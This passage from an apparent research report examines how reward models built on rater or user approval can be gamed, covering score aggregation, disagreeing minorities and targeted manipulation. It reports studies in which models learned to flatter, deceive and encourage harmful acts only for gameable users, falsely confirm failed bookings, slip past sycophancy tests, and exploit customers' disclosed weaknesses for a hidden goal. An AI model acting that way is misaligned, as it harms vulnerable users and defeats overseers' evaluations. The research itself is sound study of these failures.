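where a smaller c means more caution. A very large c gives the mean, and a c near zero gives the minimum. The variance penalty is an approximation, and it can fall below the lowest score that any judge gave. The invented statistic is an example. If nine judges in ten add nothing and the tenth adds 3 points, the exact formula with c at 1 gives a gain of 0.10, but the variance penalty in the first table gives −0.11.

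A developer could apply this formula to raters' scores instead of reward models' scores. Hahami and colleagues set c equal to τ, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With that choice, if an exploit fools a share ε of raters and leaves the rest neutral, its odds can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε), no matter how many points the fooled raters add. At τ = 0.05, an exploit that adds 3 points for a tenth of raters would rise from 1% of answers to 1.1%, compared with 80% if the developer used the mean score. The drawback is again that a minority of raters can veto an answer: if a tenth of them took off 3 points instead, the reward would fall by almost 2.9. The developer would also need to know the full spread of raters' scores, which current reward models predict poorly.

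Shared mistakes limit every rule of this kind. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a common bias leads training towards the model that best satisfies the biased average. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that such a bias cannot be detected from the judges' scores. If an answer's true quality were one point higher and every judge's error were one point lower, all the scores would stay the same. Therefore, no calculation on the scores can determine whether the judges agree because the answer is good or because they are all wrong.

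### A minority with different needs

The same problem arises when judges disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an admissions chatbot that can tell students about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose a tenth of its users gain 3 points each from this advice, while the other nine-tenths are mildly annoyed and lose 0.1 points each. The average benefit is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.21, yet the advice loses nine comparisons out of ten.

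Most of the cautious rules reject the advice too. The 0.01 quantile falls by 0.1, and the mean minus half the variance falls by 0.22. Only the worst-off-group rule might keep it, if the developer treats low-income students as a separate group and they are the least satisfied to begin with.

An exploit that charms a tenth of the students and slightly irritates the rest can produce exactly the same labels as the grant advice. Any rule that uses only the labels must treat the two answers alike, so a rule strict enough to block the exploit also blocks the grant advice.

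Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. In the grant example, the average benefit is +0.21 if the advice is worth 3 points to low-income students, but −0.08 if it is worth only 0.1 points to them. The same tenth of students choose it in both cases, so the data are identical, and any method must give the same ranking and be wrong in one case. The theorem assumes that people always choose what they prefer, however slight the preference. Asking for scores would distinguish a benefit of 3 points from one of 0.1, but would not show whether a 3-point benefit was real or imagined.

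A majority label doesn't record how much raters disagreed or what they disagreed about. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analyses HateXplain, a hate speech dataset of about 20,000 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, every worker chose hateful or offensive, but they disagreed about which.

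Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on majority labels, another on the share of annotators who chose each label, and a third with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. The separate outputs did not improve accuracy. All three classifiers were 55% to 58% accurate on disputed posts and 80% to 83% accurate on agreed ones. Some drop on disputed posts was inevitable, because the team counted the majority label as correct even when one annotator in three rejected it. More worryingly, when the majority-label classifier was wrong about a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the classifier with separate outputs.

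### Evidence from outside the labels

A developer who wants to protect low-income students without rewarding invented statistics needs information besides approval. One option is to ask raters again later. A student who received a grant would presumably still value the advice, while someone who quoted the invented survey to a colleague might have learned that it does not exist. But many raters would never find out, and Claude users who had adopted false beliefs continued to approve of the conversations.

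Giving raters the means to check claims is more promising. Suppose a tenth of raters are susceptible, and a search tool and extra time lead half of them to discover that the survey is invented. If those raters now object, 5% of all raters favour the statistic and 5% oppose it, so its gain falls to zero even if no neutral raters check anything. The same tool would confirm that the Pell Grant exists, so support for the grant advice should remain.

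A developer could turn this into a test by giving the tool to a random half of raters. In this example, raters would choose the statistic 55% of the time without the tool and 50% with it. With about 1,600 choices in each half, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The test works only for claims that raters can and will check. In the chatbot study by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations in fewer than one answer in ten. The test would also do little against flattery, which often contains no factual claim to check.

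Asking raters for reasons can help, depending on what they provide. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their label. When they split between hateful and offensive on a post, pairs who chose different labels overlapped in their highlighting about as much as pairs who chose the same one, and some highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that many had read the post properly but disagreed about where offensive becomes hateful. It also means that highlighting alone would not separate a fooled rater from a careful one, since both might mark the invented statistic.

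Raters' written reasons give a developer more information than their disagreement alone. Chua and colleagues asked their Malaysian participants to justify each judgment, and they use the country's date of independence to show how two answers can both be valid. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963. Anyone can check either reason against the history. Similarly, if a rater writes "the survey proves it", the developer knows to check the survey, whereas a rater who writes "I could not have afforded college without this" is describing a need. Reading reasons takes time, though, and a model trained to win approval might learn to give raters convincing reasons to repeat.

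Outside evidence also contains errors. Afrin and Shihab show that if a developer measures judges against one imperfect standard, the standard's random mistakes look exactly like mistakes that all the judges share. They recommend using two standards whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that verifies facts and a judge that played no part in training. The developer calculates each judge's errors against both standards and keeps only the patterns that appear in both. The standards' random mistakes then cancel out on average.

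## What if the model can tell which rater it faces?

The calculations so far have assumed that a tactic reaches every kind of rater, including those who object to it. This is roughly how anonymous annotation works. The prompt doesn't show whether the annotator checks statistics, so a model can only learn to invent statistics for everyone or for no one, and careful raters' objections lower the reward for inventing them.

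Chatbot users are less anonymous. Someone who rates their own conversation has often mentioned their job, their mood or how much they trust the chatbot, and a memory feature may have stored more from earlier conversations. A model could learn to invent statistics for users who seem impressed by numbers and give everyone else a plain answer. This exploit is targeted because the model saves it for the users who fall for it, unlike an untargeted exploit, which the model uses on everyone.

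### Avoiding the objectors

Suppose an invented statistic gains 3 points from 10% of users, loses 2 points from another 20% and leaves the rest neutral. If the model uses it on everyone, the mean score changes by

εδ − ωd = 0.1 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.1,

and training discourages it. If the model uses it only on the susceptible 10%, the objectors never see it, and the change is

εδ = +0.3.

With no loss term, the opposition threshold disappears. The tactic pays however many people would have objected.

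Targeting also raises the reward in each conversation where the tactic appears. When a reward model can't distinguish users, it can predict only the average gain, which is 0.3 points even if nobody objects. When the conversation identifies a susceptible user, the predicted gain is the full 3 points. With τ at 0.05, ideal training multiplies the odds of an invented statistic by about 400 in the first case, raising its share of answers from 1% to 80%. In the second case, it multiplies the odds by e^60, so practically every susceptible user gets an invented statistic. But only about a tenth of all answers then contain one, so a developer who read answers at random would see one less often than in the first case.

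The share ε still affects how often susceptible users appear in training, but it no longer affects the size of the reward in their conversations.

### An experiment with 2% gameable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on thumbs ratings produces this behaviour. Their "gameable" users are susceptible raters whose approval a model can win by harmful means. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

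1. The model replied to thousands of opening messages from invented users.
2. Another language model, usually a second copy of Llama, played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings counted as thumbs up, and the lowest sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. The team trained the model on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs.

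In the first experiments, every user's approval could be gamed. The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings. In one, a booking assistant whose tool always failed learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

The team then mixed the two kinds of user in the therapy setting, where people discussed problems such as gambling, drinking or theft with a chatbot therapist. The chatbot also saw notes on each user's history and character. For gameable users, the notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and the simulated ratings were higher for replies that encouraged whatever they wanted to do. For the others, the notes implied that they were independent, and the ratings were higher for sound advice.

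When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in its conversations with them and to treat the other 98% appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell. This is consistent with how the reward works, because a smaller gameable share does not reduce the reward for fooling each gameable user.

In one test, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would get him through the working week. The model, this time trained with 10% gameable users, told him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on the therapist's guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation in reply to the same message when the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress. The team had asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering. Such reasoning almost always presented the harmful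 advice as good for the user, so reading it would not have reliably exposed the tactic.

How the team chose its training examples may help explain why so few gameable users were enough. These users took part in 2% of conversations, but only the top 6% of conversations counted as thumbs up. If all of the gameable users' conversations were in that top 6%, they would make up about a third of the positive examples. Real ratings can be selective too, like the rare hearts in the study by Han and colleagues.

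### Clues other than gullibility

A note that describes a user as gullible may be an unrealistically easy clue, so Williams and colleagues tried four other versions of the therapy setting, each with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users.

| What set the gameable users apart | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A liking for red in the notes, where other users liked blue | Harmful behaviour, faster than with stated gullibility |
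| Clear differences in the opening message, with no notes | Harmful behaviour, faster than with stated gullibility |
| Subtle differences in the opening message, with no notes | Difficulty telling users apart after one message, but none after two |
| Only what they wrote later in the conversation | Harmful behaviour in 75% of gameable users' conversations and 20% of other users' |

The colour result matters most for developers because it means deleting words like "gullible" from stored profiles would not prevent targeting. The model can use any trait that happens to correlate with approval. Williams and colleagues suspect stated gullibility slowed learning because it made the model more careful at first.

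The last row shows what happens when the model often guesses wrong. If it picks out a share h of susceptible users and mistakenly picks out a share f of objectors, the mean score changes by

hεδ − fωd.

At the observed rates of 75% and 20%, the tactic in the earlier example gains 0.145 points, whereas it lost 0.1 when the model used it on everyone. But if only 2% of users are susceptible, it loses 0.035 points, because even a fairly low rate of mistakes among the many objectors outweighs the gain from so few people. The opposition threshold therefore still partly applies when the clues are weak. Williams and colleagues also expect the proportion of gameable users to matter when a model is unsure whom it faces. They did not test weak clues with a 2% minority, so it's unclear whether a model would learn to identify such a minority from those users' writing alone.

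### Why the standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran two public sycophancy tests and one toxicity test on their models. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes a correct quiz answer when the user suggests a wrong one, or praises a poem more when the user says they wrote it. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the initial model's.

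The test questions contained none of the clues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Even a test on a random sample of the simulated users would barely have shown it. A sample of 210, the number of prompts in one of the sycophancy tests, would include about four gameable users.

An evaluator who knew the clue could add it to the test questions. Finding the clue is harder, especially if it is something like a favourite colour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's answers to the kinds of conversation it saw in training, but only the developer has those conversations.

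### Users and annotators

Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be less exposed to this kind of exploit than users. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tactics that work on average across all annotators. The main exception they give is annotators who converse with the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. Those annotators' messages can reveal what they like.

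Meta has used this method more recently for the character chatbots it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CharacterFlywheel* that some annotators judged replies in other people's conversations, while others chatted with a character and judged its replies after every turn. The reward model took the conversation history as input, so it could have learned that annotators who write in a certain way approve of certain replies. The team did not report testing for this.

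Developers can also reveal something about annotators by how they assign work. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, the language of a prompt partly reveals which contractor's workforce will judge the answer. Sending medical questions to doctors has a similar effect. A model could learn to avoid a trick in medical answers and keep using it elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that people judge replies to their own messages differently. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far each response in three preference datasets agreed with the user. They then took the share of choices won by the response that agreed more with the user and subtracted the share won by the one that agreed less.

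| Who chose | Margin for agreement, all claims | Margin when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users, judging answers to their own prompts | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, playing the part of users | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Community Alignment annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ordinary users were not more drawn to agreement than annotators overall, but they favoured it much more when they had made an invalid moral claim. That could be because people like to hear that they behaved well, while an annotator with no stake in the argument doesn't care. The comparison is only suggestive, because the datasets contain different prompts and responses and this is one category among many.

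### One conversation, one rater

Panels do not help directly against targeted exploits, because each conversation is rated only by its user, and there is nobody to outvote them. Pooling the ratings of similar users doesn't help either. If most people with a certain trait fall for the tactic, most of their ratings will favour it, and a penalty for disagreement will have little effect because they mostly agree.

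The developer has to add an outside judge, either a person or another model, who reads the conversation but is not the tactic's target. Williams and colleagues used language models as judges to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings but not in others.

If the reward includes a penalty based on the judge's verdict, that penalty has to match the tactic's gain in the individual conversation. Suppose a tactic adds 3 points for 2% of users. Its average gain across all users is 0.06 points, so subtracting that average wherever the tactic appears would still leave a gain of 2.94 points.

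A developer could also withhold the clues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems may need to leave out a user's profile when the task requires correcting the user. This would make targeting harder, but the favourite-colour and conversation-only results suggest that a model could use whatever clues remain.

### Are larger models safer?

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were gameable. After training, they measured how much more harmfully each model treated the gameable users than the others, and correlated this gap with model size. A correlation of −1 would mean that the gap always shrank as models got larger, and +1 that it always grew.

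| Setting | How the model could recognise gameable users | Correlation between size and gap |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Character traits stated in the prompt | −0.84 |
| Advice on a risky action | Validation-seeking style of writing | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Entrenched style of writing | +0.72 |

Larger models were more careful when the prompt stated that a user was vulnerable, but better at exploiting users when the models had to infer the vulnerability. To check whether other differences between the settings were responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. The correlation moved most of the way to the therapy result only after they had both described the chatbot as a therapist and removed the differences in writing style.

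This is bad news for ordinary chatbots, since few conversations include a statement that the user is easily led. But the largest of these models is far smaller than today's leading ones, and the pattern may not continue.

The caution in the therapy setting came from safety training. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models. The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training could reinforce a harmful reply only if it was among those five. They point out that KTO, as Williams and colleagues used it, picks extreme cases from a much larger pool, so it can select a harmful reply that the model rarely gives.

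A sycophancy test given before training predicted exploitation well in the advice setting, where safer scores went with smaller gaps (correlation −0.87), but it did not predict exploitation in therapy.

### Has this happened with real users?

There seems to be no public evidence yet that a model has learned from real users' approval to use a harmful tactic only on the people it works on. Both targeting experiments used only simulated users. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be costly and might be unethical, and argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies.

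Companies train models on real users' reactions. Han and colleagues built a reward model that predicted heart reactions from up to ten turns of a conversation, and hearts were concentrated in areas such as emotional bonding with the chatbot and personal writing. Those turns therefore contained information that could have been used to target particular users. The overall rise in hearts doesn't show whether a few users were treated differently.

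Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model could predict that balance by recognising the type without judging the reply. This shortcut alone would not teach the AI a tactic, because it adds the same bonus to every possible reply in the conversation. But it shows that such models readily learn who tends to approve and when.

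Personal information can make models more agreeable even without training on that person's ratings. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models either a student's conversations or a memory profile based on them. With the profile, overly agreeable personal advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that OpenAI had no evidence of a broad increase.

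Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect with 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users. Placing the user's own profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while another person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 points across the models. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from those who seemed open to it. Many models already tailor their agreement to the user, so this behavior would not have to arise by chance during training on approval.

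The clearest sign of targeting in released models comes from a study in which the researchers supplied the goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to advise customers choosing between two options, then secretly instructed each model to promote the option it had not recommended. The scripted customers mentioned either a vulnerability or its opposite, such as money being extremely tight or money being no problem.

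Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money trouble to push the hidden goal. Given a plain instruction, the nine open models used a customer's finances as a sales argument 10.4 percentage points more often when money was tight, after adjusting for their behavior without the instruction. The difference for anxiety was 6.7 points. The models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who claimed to know a lot. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the hidden option. The models were following an instruction, so the study shows that they can turn a disclosed weakness into a sales argument, but not whether users' approval would teach them to.

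Jiang and colleagues also tested how well an outside judge could spot the exploitation. Detectors trained for the task distinguished exploitative sales arguments from ordinary ones with 79% accuracy, while general-purpose language models averaged at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained detectors did worse on vulnerabilities absent from their training data. A judge of user feedback would have the same difficulty, since the developer may not know in advance which weakness a model will learn to exploit.
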